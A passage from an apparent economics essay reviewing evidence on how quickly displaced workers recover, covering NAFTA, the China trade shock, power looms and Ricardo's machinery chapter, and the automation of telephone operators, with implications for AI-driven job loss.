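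None of these tests measures how fast workers adjusted, and a model could have forecast every trade flow correctly without predicting how long displaced workers would be out of work. But the trade results still matter for judging the labor forecasts. If trade grew several times more than economists expected, more jobs were probably at risk than they expected, and the losses could have been larger than forecast even if each displaced worker had found a new job as quickly as predicted.

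### Wages and jobs in the exposed places

Studies of what happened to workers came much later. Hakobyan and McLaren (2016), in *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA*, used US census data from 1990 and 2000. They measured each industry's vulnerability to Mexican imports and each locality's dependence on vulnerable industries, then compared wage growth. Wages grew dramatically more slowly for blue-collar workers in the most affected industries. They also grew more slowly for blue-collar workers in the most affected places, even those in service jobs that don't compete with imports. A waiter's wages in a textile town can grow more slowly because mill workers eat out less, or because some of them apply for jobs as waiters.

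These differences were much larger than other economists' estimates of NAFTA's effect on the average American. Both can be right, because large losses for a few people can come with a small gain for everyone else. The forecast of wage changes below 1 percent may have been about right for the country, but it was badly wrong for the workers most exposed.

Hakobyan and McLaren also found that places where tariff protection was expected to end began to adjust before it did. Workers there seem to have earned a little more for a while. One explanation is that people stopped moving into jobs they expected to disappear, so employers had to pay more to keep the workers they had. Labor markets can evidently respond to a shock before it arrives, whereas critics of economists usually describe them as slow to adjust.

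Mexico also cut its tariffs on American goods, which should have helped the US industries that export to Mexico. But in a preliminary follow-up, *Local-Labor-Market Effects of NAFTA*, Hakobyan and McLaren (2018) found slower blue-collar wage growth in those industries and places as well. Either the export gains went to someone other than blue-collar workers, or the exposed industries were struggling for reasons that had little to do with tariffs. The second explanation would weaken the original finding.

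The wage data stop in 2000, only six years after NAFTA began, so they can't show how long the damage lasted. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing that. It ranks US counties by the share of their 1990 employment in industries vulnerable to NAFTA and follows them year by year before and after 1994. The most exposed counties suffered "large and persistent employment losses" relative to the others. An earlier draft dates the start of the losses to the mid-1990s and finds that government transfer programs made up for only a modest part of them.

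These are relative losses. If employment grows by 10 percent in most counties and by 2 percent in an exposed one, the method records a loss of about 8 percent, even though the exposed county has more jobs than before. The method also tracks counties rather than people, so a worker who moved away and found a job elsewhere still counts toward the county's loss. After 2001, a larger surge of imports from China hit many of the same industries, which makes it harder to say how long NAFTA's own effect would have lasted.

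### National gains and local losses

Defenders of the forecasts can point out that national employment stayed high. Fox and colleagues report that later studies generally found small effects on employment, prices and welfare, as the early models had predicted. Economists also built the models to estimate long-run gains, and Arnold warned that most of them did not forecast the future of the economy.

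This defense is strong for the national question, and a slow adjustment might not have changed the answer. The study that forecast 55,300 job moves also implied a gain of about $92,000 a year for each one, or $5 billion a year in total. Suppose all 55,300 workers lost their jobs at once, each had earned $30,000 a year, and employment recovered with a half-life of six months. The formula for total loss then gives about 40,000 lost years of work, worth $1.2 billion. With a half-life of eight years, it gives about 640,000 lost years, worth $19 billion. Ten years of the full gain would be worth about $51 billion, which is more than the loss in either case.

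The half-life, however, makes a sixteenfold difference to the workers, and the models didn't estimate it. Arnold nevertheless wrote that people in shrinking industries would be hurt "temporarily", and Matusz and Tarr later treated short spells of unemployment as normal. High national employment in the late 1990s can't show that either statement was right, because both were about the workers who lost their jobs. The American Economic Association's *The political consequences of NAFTA* (2024) introduces the work of Choi and colleagues by saying that the costs were far greater than many people at the time would have imagined.

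The charge that economists ignored the transition is largely true of NAFTA. It is harder to prove that they expected too short a half-life, because they rarely stated one and also misjudged the shock. Trade grew much more than the models predicted. The tariff cuts may also have been less gradual than the economists' letter suggested. Fox and colleagues cite an average phase-out of only 1.4 years for US tariffs, compared with 5.6 years for Mexico's, although some of the most protected goods had much longer. A forecaster who had the right half-life but misjudged the size and timing of the shock would still have been surprised by what happened in the exposed counties.

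## US labor markets after the surge in Chinese imports

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 percent in 1991 to 17.6 percent in 2015. Economists call the effect of this growth on industries in other countries the China trade shock. The shock is a better test of beliefs about recovery than NAFTA is, because economists had already published an estimate of how fast American regions recover from job losses. China's share of the US market also stopped growing around 2010, which leaves nine years before the pandemic to look for a recovery.

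### What economists expected

The U.S. International Trade Commission, a federal agency that studies trade, gave the government forecasts in *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999). It used a general equilibrium model to compare the economy of 1998 with the same economy if China had already made the tariff cuts it offered in April 1999. In the model, the cuts raised US imports from China by 6.9 percent and exports to China by 10.1 percent. They changed US output and wages by less than 0.05 percent. The worst-hit industries were footwear and leather, which shrank by 1.9 percent, and clothing, which shrank by 1.2 percent.

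These numbers are small partly because the model addressed a narrow question. When China joined the WTO, the United States had to change almost nothing except its textile and clothing quotas, which it phased out, so the model mostly estimated the indirect effects of China's own tariff cuts. The Commission expected China's economy and trade to keep changing "whether China joins the WTO or not", and the model left that growth out. US imports of Chinese manufactures rose by $292 billion between 2000 and 2012, compared with $4.4 billion in the model. It would be unfair to call the whole difference a forecast error, but anyone who used the model as a guide to the next decade would have been badly misled.

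The Commission forecast that removing the quotas would raise China's share of US clothing imports by about 18 percentage points, to over 30 percent by 2010. It expected other exporting countries to bear much of the loss, and American clothing workers to feel the worst of their share after 2004. The Commission lacked the data to estimate how many jobs would be lost. Its model also assumed, as most of the NAFTA models had, that workers could change industries "relatively easily and without cost", so it could not show how long they would be out of work. One dissenter at the time was Scott (1999), who argued in *China Can Wait*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, that the deal would harm workers in both countries.

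*Regional Evolutions* (Blanchard and Katz, 1992) was a well-known source for economists who wanted to know how quickly a state recovers from job losses. Blanchard and Katz started with Massachusetts, where unemployment rose from 3.2 percent in 1987 to 9.0 percent in 1991, and asked when a state in that position returns to normal. They measured employment, unemployment and labor force participation in each state relative to the national average, and traced what usually happened after a sudden loss of jobs. Unemployment rose and participation fell a little, and both returned to normal after about five to seven years, while wages took about ten.

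In their simplest model, 65 percent of the initial rise in unemployment remained after two years, 44 percent after three and 4 percent after nine, a half-life of a little under three years. But when a state suddenly lost 1 percent of its jobs, its employment ended up permanently about 1.5 percent lower relative to the rest of the country. Unemployment returned to normal "not because employment picks up, but because workers leave the state".

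Suppose a state has 1,000 workers and 950 jobs, so unemployment is 5 percent. If it permanently loses 19 jobs, unemployment rises to 6.9 percent. After 20 workers move away, 931 jobs remain for 980 workers, and unemployment is 5 percent again. Blanchard and Katz thus had evidence for expecting unemployment to return to normal fairly quickly, but the return depended on people being willing to move.

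Their evidence also covered whole states and typical shocks, mostly between 1950 and 1990. Americans have since become less likely to move between states, but Foschi (2025) cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean they respond less to a local slump, since most moves have other causes.

### Comparing commuting zones

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, tested whether places hit by Chinese imports recovered in this way. They divided the continental United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which people live and work, and calculated how exposed each zone was:

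exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports as a percentage of the US market for its products)

If furniture makers employ 10 percent of a zone's workers and Chinese furniture imports grow by 20 percent of the US furniture market, furniture adds 2 points to the zone's exposure. In a zone where furniture makers employ 1 percent of workers, the same import growth adds 0.2 points. The average zone had an exposure of 0.89 for 2000 to 2012. North Hickory, North Carolina, where 43 percent of workers had manufacturing jobs, had an exposure of 4.4.

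The researchers then estimated how exposure affected local employment:

change in local employment ratio = national trend + β × exposure + effects of other local traits + error

They ran this calculation separately for every end year up to 2019, so the values of β show whether the damage grew or faded. The other traits included education, age and the share of jobs in manufacturing. Because the calculation allows for manufacturing's share of jobs, it mainly compares factory towns that made the goods China exported with factory towns that made something else.

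Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more. A housing boom, for instance, raises both furniture imports and employment in American furniture factories, which would hide job losses caused by the imports. Autor and colleagues therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, to isolate the part of US import growth that came from changes within China. This works as long as the other countries did not have the same booms in the same industries.

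### Damage that remained in 2019

The import shock stopped growing after 2010 but did not reverse. China supplied 23.4 percent of US manufacturing imports in 2010 and 23.6 percent in 2018. Some production moved to Vietnam and its neighbors, but the share from low-income Southeast Asian countries rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

The job losses kept growing for several years after 2010 and had barely begun to reverse by 2019. Each extra point of exposure had lowered manufacturing jobs as a share of the working-age population by 1.45 points by 2007, 1.90 points by 2015 and 1.79 points by 2019. For jobs of all kinds, the reduction was largest in 2017, at 1.91 points, and was still 1.74 points in 2019. If the losses had started to shrink in 2010 with a half-life of three years, only an eighth of them would have been left by 2019.

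The estimate for all jobs has a plausible range of about −0.3 to −3.2, so we can be fairly confident that exposed places still had lower employment in 2019, but much less confident about how much lower.

In their abstract, Autor and colleagues estimate that greater import competition lowered the manufacturing employment-to-population ratio by 1.54 percentage points, or 55 percent of the actual fall, and that 86 percent of this loss showed up as a drop in overall employment. Both estimates are midpoints between results from two sets of data. One counts jobs, so a person with two jobs appears twice, and the other uses household surveys to count employed people.

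| Effect in a zone of average exposure | Counting jobs, 2001–2019 | Counting people with jobs, 2000–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the manufacturing employment ratio | 1.59 points | 1.49 points |
| Fall in the overall employment ratio | 1.55 points | 1.09 points |
| Overall fall as a share of the manufacturing fall | 97% | 74% |

The 86 percent is the midpoint of the bottom row. For every 100 manufacturing jobs lost, after allowing for changes in population, total employment was lower by 86 because other industries made up for only 14. The method tracks places rather than people, so the figure does not show what share of laid-off workers never worked again.

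Far fewer people left the exposed zones than Blanchard and Katz's results would suggest. The population clearly fell only among immigrants and among US-born adults aged 25 to 39. Government payments to exposed zones rose, but mostly through Social Security and Medicare, which people generally receive after retiring or because they are medically unable to work.

The effect differed sharply between more and less educated zones. Autor and colleagues found that the less educated zones lost 2.47 points of overall employment for each point of exposure, while their working-age population hardly changed. In the more educated zones, the working-age population fell by about 9 percent for each point of exposure, and the employment ratio eventually rose. A forecaster who relied on Blanchard and Katz would have been roughly right about the more educated zones but badly wrong about places like North Hickory,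 where fewer than one in six working-age adults had a degree.

Earlier shocks also varied in their effects on local employment. US coal mining began a long decline in 1980, and in 2006 the zones that depended most on it still had lower employment rates as a result. But Eriksson and colleagues, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that the surge in imports of Japanese cars and other durable goods between 1975 and 1985 had no effect on local employment rates. The places exposed to competition from East Asia in those years were richer and better educated than those that later competed with China. Someone who had studied only the Japanese case would have had good reason to expect little lasting damage from Chinese imports.

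### New workers in old factory towns

*Places versus people*, by Autor and colleagues, uses annual Census Bureau records of individual workers' jobs and earnings to follow the people who had worked in exposed zones in 2000. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) explains the findings for a general audience.

By 2013, growth in other industries had fully made up for the lost manufacturing jobs, and from then on employment grew faster in exposed zones than elsewhere. Most of the difference from the 2021 finding, that other industries made up for almost none of the loss, comes from counting jobs rather than dividing them by population. Suppose a town has 700 jobs and 1,000 people of working age. It loses 30 factory jobs and gains 50 jobs in shops and clinics, while its working-age population grows to 1,060. The town now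 has 20 more jobs, but its employment ratio has fallen from 70 percent to 68 percent.

The two papers are harder to reconcile on immigration. In 2021, Autor and colleagues found that exposure had reduced the number of foreign-born residents by 2019. According to the later paper, large numbers of immigrants moved to exposed zones after 2010 and helped drive the recovery in jobs. The papers use different data, and a place can attract new immigrant workers while losing other immigrants. Still, the size and causes of the population changes in these places are less settled than the fall in their employment ratios.

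The new jobs went mostly to people who were under 18 in 2000 and to immigrants whose first US job was in the area. Women accounted for more than three quarters of the net growth in employment between 2000 and 2019. Nearly all the lost manufacturing jobs had paid middle or high wages, but about two thirds of the net growth was in jobs in the bottom third of the earnings distribution, so pay often stayed lower even where the number of jobs recovered.

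Most of the original manufacturing workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their earnings grew more slowly than those of similar workers elsewhere. Few moved into other industries. The original workers also became less likely to move away, the opposite of what Blanchard and Katz's account would predict. Employment fell sharply among those who had started in the bottom third of earners, while those in the top third had almost caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019.

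Exposed workers were more likely to leave the labor force at first, but this difference had mostly disappeared by 2019, probably in part because the workers they were compared with had also reached retirement. The smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that exposed workers recovered.

Fifty-six percent of the fall in manufacturing employment came from fewer young people entering the industry. Layoff figures alone would therefore have missed much of the change. A young person who would once have gone to work in a furniture factory may have found a different job, or none, without being counted as a displaced worker.

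### A model in which adjustment takes 13 years

Economists have since built models that trace the path of adjustment as well as its endpoint. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro published the best-known model of the China trade shock in 2019. They divided the US labor market by state and industry. In each period, a worker earns the going wage in one of these markets and then decides whether to stay or move, comparing options of this form:

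value of moving = expected future benefit of the new market − cost of moving + personal preference for the new market

Suppose a textile worker in North Carolina would gain $30,000 over time by taking a warehouse job in Texas, but moving would cost the equivalent of $40,000. The worker will go only if some personal reason, such as a sister in Houston, makes the move worth at least another $10,000. Few people have such a reason in any one period, but new reasons keep coming up, so workers leave a declining market gradually. In the model, the speed of adjustment depends on the cost of moving and on how much people's preferences vary.

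According to Autor and colleagues, workers in this model have largely finished moving between industries and states by 2013, 13 years after the shock begins. If "largely" means nine tenths, and the whole shock had arrived at the start, the half-life of the adjustment would be about four years. The model's shock built up over seven years, so the underlying half-life must be shorter. That speed is close to what Blanchard and Katz found. In the data, however, exposed places still had lower employment ratios in 2019.

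The comparison shows that a model can include moving costs and a full path of adjustment and still have workers adjust faster than they seem to have done. It does not test a forecast, because Caliendo and colleagues wrote long after the event and set the size of the shock to match imports that had already arrived.

The model also makes the unusual assumption that anyone who wants a job at the going wage can find one. People are jobless only because they prefer what they can do at home, such as housework or childcare, to the wages on offer. Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vásquez changed this by limiting how quickly wages can fall. In their version, the shock causes unemployment in exposed places while wages adjust.

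Suppose a town has 100 workers, and after the imports arrive its employers want only 90 of them at the current wage. Employers would hire one more person for each 1 percent cut in wages. If wages can fall freely, they drop by 10 percent at once and everyone keeps working. If they can fall by only 2 percent a year, eight people are out of work after one year, six after two years and none after five.

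Limiting how fast wages can fall makes the model's unemployment more realistic, but the town still returns to full employment, and the date depends on the limit the economist chooses. If wages could actually fall by only 1 percent a year, the return would take ten years. The limit also can't explain why people stop looking for work, unless the model gives them some alternative to a job.

Standard models of the shock also seem to understate how much its effect on incomes varied from place to place. Autor and colleagues compared how much the shock changed average incomes in different zones. In the data, the standard deviation of these changes, a measure of how widely they vary, was 1.22 percentage points. In a model by Galle and colleagues, it was 0.31, even though workers in that model cannot move between regions. Making it harder for workers to find jobs barely changed the result. Economists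 have not yet settled why the models show less variation than the data.

### From local losses to a national total

Like the county comparisons for NAFTA, a comparison of commuting zones measures only relative losses, so it cannot show how the country as a whole did. Suppose the employment ratio falls by 2 points in an exposed town relative to an unexposed town of the same size. The exposed town may have lost 2 points while the other stayed the same, for an average loss of 1 point. It may instead have lost 1 point while the other gained 1, leaving the average unchanged. Or both may have lost employment, by 3 points and 1 point, for an average loss of 2 points.

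The 1.54-point figure, which is β multiplied by the average exposure, avoids this problem only by assuming that zones with no exposure were unaffected. The national loss was smaller if cheap Chinese parts helped factories in those zones to expand, and larger if those zones lost customers in the exposed ones. Nationally, jobs as a share of the working-age population rose by 0.19 points between 2001 and 2019, which could mean either that the shock did little national damage or that other changes made up for it.

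To measure how far the damage spread, Autor and colleagues added the exposure of all other zones to their calculation, giving more weight to large and nearby ones. The results hardly changed, which makes it less likely that spillovers between neighboring zones distort them. But this method could easily miss effects that reach the whole country equally, such as a change in interest rates. Other researchers they cite found job losses among companies that supplied the industries hit by imports. Leaving those losses out would understate the damage.

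Another objection is that the shock moved jobs from manufacturing to services. Bloom and colleagues found that industries outside manufacturing added more jobs in exposed zones than elsewhere. In 2021, Autor and colleagues could not reproduce this result for the average zone, but they confirmed Bloom and colleagues' finding that more educated zones eventually more than made up for their losses while less educated ones did not. They later found that exposed zones had regained their jobs by 2013, which brings the two sides closer, at least on the number of jobs.

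Autor and colleagues cite research finding that 40 percent of the trade-induced movement of jobs from manufacturing to other work took place between locations of the same company. A company might close a plant in the rural South and hire designers and managers in a city with many graduates. Its total employment might not change, but few of the plant's workers would get the new jobs. Such cases weaken the claim that imports destroyed jobs nationally, but they don't make the adjustment any quicker for the workers who lost their jobs.

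Exports did less to offset the losses than supporters of trade with China might have hoped. Between 2000 and 2012, US imports of manufactured goods from China grew about four times as much as exports of manufactured goods to China. In Germany, exports grew alongside imports, and job gains in exporting regions helped offset losses elsewhere. But in most other major European economies, as in the United States, imports from China rose quickly while exports to China grew only modestly.

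Consumers gained from cheaper goods, and the models generally show a slight benefit to the United States as a whole. When the Brookings Institution published the 2021 study by Autor and colleagues, Hanson likewise said that nothing in it "challenges the idea that free trade raises gross domestic product". The study compares each zone's estimated loss of income with three possible values for the national gain. The smallest comes from the models, the second is simply twice that, and the largest comes from a study of consumer prices by Jaravel and Sager.

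| Assumed national gain in real income | Zones that still lost on average | Share of the population in those zones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% | 82 | 6.3% |

Even with the largest national gain, average income fell in commuting zones where about one in sixteen Americans lived. The income estimates behind the table are only marginally significant, so the number of these zones is uncertain. The range still shows how much that number depends on the national gain, which comparing commuting zones cannot measure.

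## Power looms and automatic telephone exchanges

Automation is closer than import competition to what AI may do, because it moves work to machines rather than to people in other countries. Economists have good evidence on the automation of weaving in Britain after about 1800 and of telephone switching in the United States after 1920.

### Ricardo's change of mind

The belief that workers who lose their jobs to machines will soon find new ones is more than two hundred years old. Economists call it compensation theory. The British economist David Ricardo explained it in a chapter on machinery that he added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, mainly to say why he no longer fully believed it.

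Suppose a machine lets the same number of workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Half the stocking makers lose their jobs. The owner still has the money that paid their wages and wants to earn a profit on it. People's desire for goods other than food has no clear limit, so the owner can hire the same workers to make something else. Wages stay the same and stockings get cheaper, so workers end up better off. The only harm in this account is the "inconvenience" of moving workers and capital from one trade to another, and the theory includes no estimate of how long that takes.

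Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, recount that in 1819 Ricardo was still telling Parliament that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. Two years later he published an example in which they did. In it, a capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay workers, who produce food and other necessities. One year, half the workers build a machine instead.

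| | Before the machine | While half the workers build it | The year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is as rich as before, but £7,500 that used to pay wages is now invested in the machine. The remaining £5,500 pays fewer than half of the workers. The example contradicts compensation theory's assumption that the money for wages would still be available after the machine was introduced.

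Even so, Ricardo expected employment to recover. Machinery makes goods cheaper, so the capitalist can live as well as before on less money and save the rest. Ricardo wrote that these savings "must soon create a fund" larger than the one lost, and that the demand for labor would then be as high as ever. If the capitalist adds £1,500 a year to the wage fund, replacing the missing £7,500 takes five years. At £500 a year it takes 15 years, and at £200 more than 37. Ricardo no longer believed the disruption would be trivial, but he still assumed a quick return to equilibrium and gave no figures for saving to support that assumption.

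Ricardo also thought the example exaggerated the danger. He wrote that inventions usually arrive gradually and tend to be funded from new savings rather than from money already used for wages. In that case, demand for labor keeps growing, but more slowly.

### From spinning to weaving

Ricardo's earlier confidence had some basis in the recent history of cotton. Workers spin cotton into yarn, then weave the yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Machines cut this to 2,000 hours after 1780 and to 300 by about 1795. Some hand spinners lost their work, but cheap yarn created great demand for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, cost little to start and could provide a living at home, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners.

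Acemoglu and Johnson describe the years from about 1780 to 1800 as a golden age for weavers. They quote the historians Hammond and Hammond, who thought that the fast recovery in spinning had led many economists to expect "a similarly painless process in every case".

The power loom, which wove cloth by machine in factories, spread during the 1810s and became fully competitive in the 1820s. Handloom weavers' wages, adjusted for prices, more than halved between 1806 and 1820, a fall of about 5 percent a year. Within a few decades, several hundred thousand skilled weavers had lost their trade to a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less and worked in dangerous conditions.

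The power loom can't explain the whole fall in wages, since much of it came before the machine was fully competitive. Handloom weaving was probably also overcrowded, because the low cost of entry that had helped displaced spinners also drew in other workers. A spinner who took up weaving in 1790 would have looked like a success for compensation theory in 1800, but might have lost more than half of their real income by 1820.

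Weavers had few other jobs to move into. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new kinds of work that needed people were not widespread until after about 1850. Workers also had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Weavers' grievances added to the demand for political reform, and in August 1819 the authorities forcibly broke up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester. Ricardo had just entered Parliament, where he sat on a committee on poor relief. Acemoglu and Johnson think what he saw there probably changed his mind, though nobody has established exactly when.

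### Output and wages across Britain

Weavers were only one group of workers, but compensation theory is about the whole economy. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared output per worker with real wages for Britain as a whole. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who published an account of the English working class in 1845.

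| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wages, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

In Allen's explanation, the new inventions needed a great deal of capital for machines, housing and growing cities. Capital was scarce, so profits rose and wages did not. The owners invested part of their higher profits. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose with output.

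This is close to the process Ricardo described in 1821, in which savings from profits restore the demand for labor. Ricardo expected this to happen soon, but if Allen is right, it took four or five decades after technical progress sped up. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 would have been nearly 60 by 1840.

Population growth also contributed to the delay. When Allen ran his model without it, the pause in wages disappeared because the economy had fewer new workers to equip. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly. In Allen's model, the pause required both rapid population growth and a burst of new technology that capital accumulation had not yet caught up with.

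Other economic historians dispute the size of the gap between wages and output, and some doubt that there was one. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that Allen's method gives 39 percent growth in output per worker, rather than 46. The 12 percent figure for wage growth came from an earlier series by Feinstein, while the series Allen used for most of the analysis gives 18 percent. Clark, and later Humphries and Weisdorf, estimated much faster wage growth. The table compares the four wage series with a newer estimate that output per worker rose by 38.4 percent.

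| Wage series | Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 | Compared with output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 26 points behind |
| Allen | 18% | 20 points behind |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 3 points behind |
| Clark | 46.5% | 8 points ahead |

Whether British workers as a whole had to wait for their share of the gains therefore depends on which series is used. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher series. Allen argues that some of Clark's price data are worse than Feinstein's, and that even Clark's figures show a pause in wage growth, though a milder one.

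Crafts also objects to how Allen calculated labor's share of national income. Suppose the price of cloth halves while a weaver's money wage and the price of bread stay the same. A family that spends most of its money on food is hardly better off, but a mill owner must now sell twice as much cloth to pay the same wage. Allen measured wages by what workers could buy, and on that basis labor's share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, returning to its old level only around 1900. Crafts measured wages against the prices of everything Britain produced and found that labor's share rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860. Profits still took a growing share, but at the expense of landowners rather than workers.

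For Crafts, the main surprise is how slowly output itself grew. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by only about 16 percent and real wages by about 12 percent. The population grew so fast that, judging by earlier experience, wages should have fallen by about a quarter. On this reading, British workers as a group did fairly well, but there were few gains to share.

The forecast still fails for weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge the debate over national wages but call the collapse of wages in weaving "incontrovertible". As with NAFTA, a forecast could be about right for the average worker but badly wrong for the most exposed workers.

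### Replacing the telephone operators

In the early days of the telephone, an operator connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1920, this was one of the most common jobs for American women, and about 4 percent of young, white, US-born working women did it. The work grew faster than the number of subscribers because each new subscriber adds more possible connections than the last. The 1,000th to join an exchange adds 999, and the 10,000th adds 9,999.

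Mechanical switches let callers make their own connections by turning a dial. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, took nearly a century to adopt them fully. In 1917 its engineers began to recommend mechanical switching for large cities, and company records from that decade include a projection that it would cut the number of operators there by up to 80 percent. The projection didn't cover how soon the women would find other work, so the episode can't show whether anyone misjudged the half-life of the disruption, but it offers unusually good evidence on the recovery.

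Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the fact that cities switched to dial at different times. Preparations took two or three years, but the switch took a few minutes and, in smaller cities, usually covered everyone at once. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. The researchers found the dates in AT&T's archives and in more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. Their main sample had 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

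They then compared changes between one census and the next:

effect of dial = change in cities that switched − change in similar-sized cities that did not

The comparison would be misleading if AT&T had chosen cities where women's job prospects were already improving. But city size explained the timing of the switch far better than anything else the researchers measured, and employment had followed similar trends in both groups of cities before it.

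### What happened to the existing operators

Following individual operators was difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees from FamilySearch, a genealogy website whose users link their ancestors to census records. They traced more than 27,000 operators from the 1920 or 1930 census to the next one. They also matched most of these operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhood, to account for local changes that affected everyone.

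In cities that kept manual switching, about a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later. In cities that automated, the figure was about 8 percentage points lower. According to AT&T memos, turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, so most of the women would have left anyway. This is why the effect may look small for a machine that replaced most of the work.

Operators over 25 were the most likely to have made a career of the job, and they lost the most. They were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to be operators at the next census, and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. More than half of the operator jobs these women lost were therefore not replaced by other work. The effects on younger operators' employment were smaller and less certain.

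Compared with similar operators elsewhere, women who were still working were about 10 percentage points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation than the one they started in, and their occupations typically paid about 5 percent less. These figures probably understate some losses, because the researchers knew each woman's occupation but not her wage. Few operators found other work in the telephone industry, and older ones became more likely to leave town.

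The US Women's Bureau got similar results when it surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, including in shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less.

The census data can't give a half-life for these losses because they show each woman only twice, ten years apart, and her city could have switched at any time in between. An operator whose exchange switched in 1929 had about a year to adjust before the 1930 census, while one whose exchange switched in 1921 had nine. The results therefore mix early and late stages of recovery, and they don't follow the women past 1940.

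### What happened to the next cohorts

The switch to automatic exchanges affected young women who had not yet started work very differently. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched, close to what AT&T had projected for large cities. The lost jobs, which had made up nearly 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, US-born women, did not come back. Because turnover was high, the switch may have closed off a first job for several times that many women.

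Yet later cohorts were about as likely to be working as earlier ones. Among all women aged 16 to 25 in this group, the share who were operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no increase in the share who were married or in school, so these young women had not left the labor market for either.

The estimate is a tiny rise, but its plausible range runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, which does not quite exclude a loss as large as the operator jobs themselves. But the researchers also saw which occupations grew after a city switched, and those gains roughly match the loss of operator jobs. The table shows changes in the share of working women in each occupation.

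| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 points | −1.16 points |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 points | +0.44 points |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 points | +0.55 points |
| Beauty parlor workers | +0.12 points | +0.11 points |

Office jobs paid about as much as operating a switchboard, but restaurant jobs paid less. The youngest women relied more on restaurant work, and they ended up in occupations that paid about 2 percent less on average than the ones they would otherwise have held. Wages within occupations did not clearly fall, though the data are too rough to rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

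Much of the new secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of a medical stenographer, who took notes for doctors. They suggest that doctors and lawyers may have wanted such help earlier but could not compete with the telephone company to hire young women.

In cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, however, young women's employment fell after the switch to dial. How quickly newcomers found work seems to have depended on whether other employers could hire.

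### Recovery for newcomers but not for the displaced

In a city that switched to dial telephones a few years after 1920, young women in 1930 were probably as likely to have jobs as they would have been with manual switching. But the people who had been operators in 1920 were probably worse off than if they had kept their switchboards. People who worried in the 1920s that dial would leave the next generation without work therefore overestimated how long the disruption would last, while anyone who told the operators they would soon recover underestimated it.

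National figures would not have helped with either forecast. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on the history of the job, says the number of operators at AT&T peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, when most of the company's telephones already had dials. The network was growing so fast that the national total could rise even as city after city lost most of its local operators.

A labor market can therefore absorb new entrants quickly while the people it displaced never regain their position. The evidence on the telephone operators stops at the next census, so it doesn't show whether they ever recovered. The case for permanent loss is stronger for the handloom weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson quote economic historians who say that, by many estimates, British wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity. Later generations of workers shared in the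 gains, but by then most of the weavers of 1806 were old or dead.

AI might be harder on new entrants than the dial was. Mechanical switching replaced a single occupation while offices were hiring large numbers of young women, whereas AI can do parts of many jobs at once, possibly including those that newcomers would otherwise move into. But local operators lost their work more abruptly than most people whose jobs are at risk today, and Feigenbaum and Gross note that a slower change would give future workers more time to choose a different education or career. A slower change would help a 50-year-old with decades in the occupation much less.

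## National unemployment after recessions and the pandemic

National unemployment is the best evidence for the assumption that labor markets return to equilibrium. It has fallen at a fairly regular pace after every US recession since the Second World War. It has also fallen faster than official forecasters expected, slightly faster after 2011 and much faster after the pandemic.

### A steady pace over ten recoveries

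Hall and Kudlyak (2022), in *The Inexorable Recoveries of Unemployment*, studied the ten US recoveries between 1949 and February 2020. They dated the start of each recovery from the peak in unemployment and fitted this equation to the monthly figures that followed:

log of unemployment rate = starting value − pace × years since the peak + error

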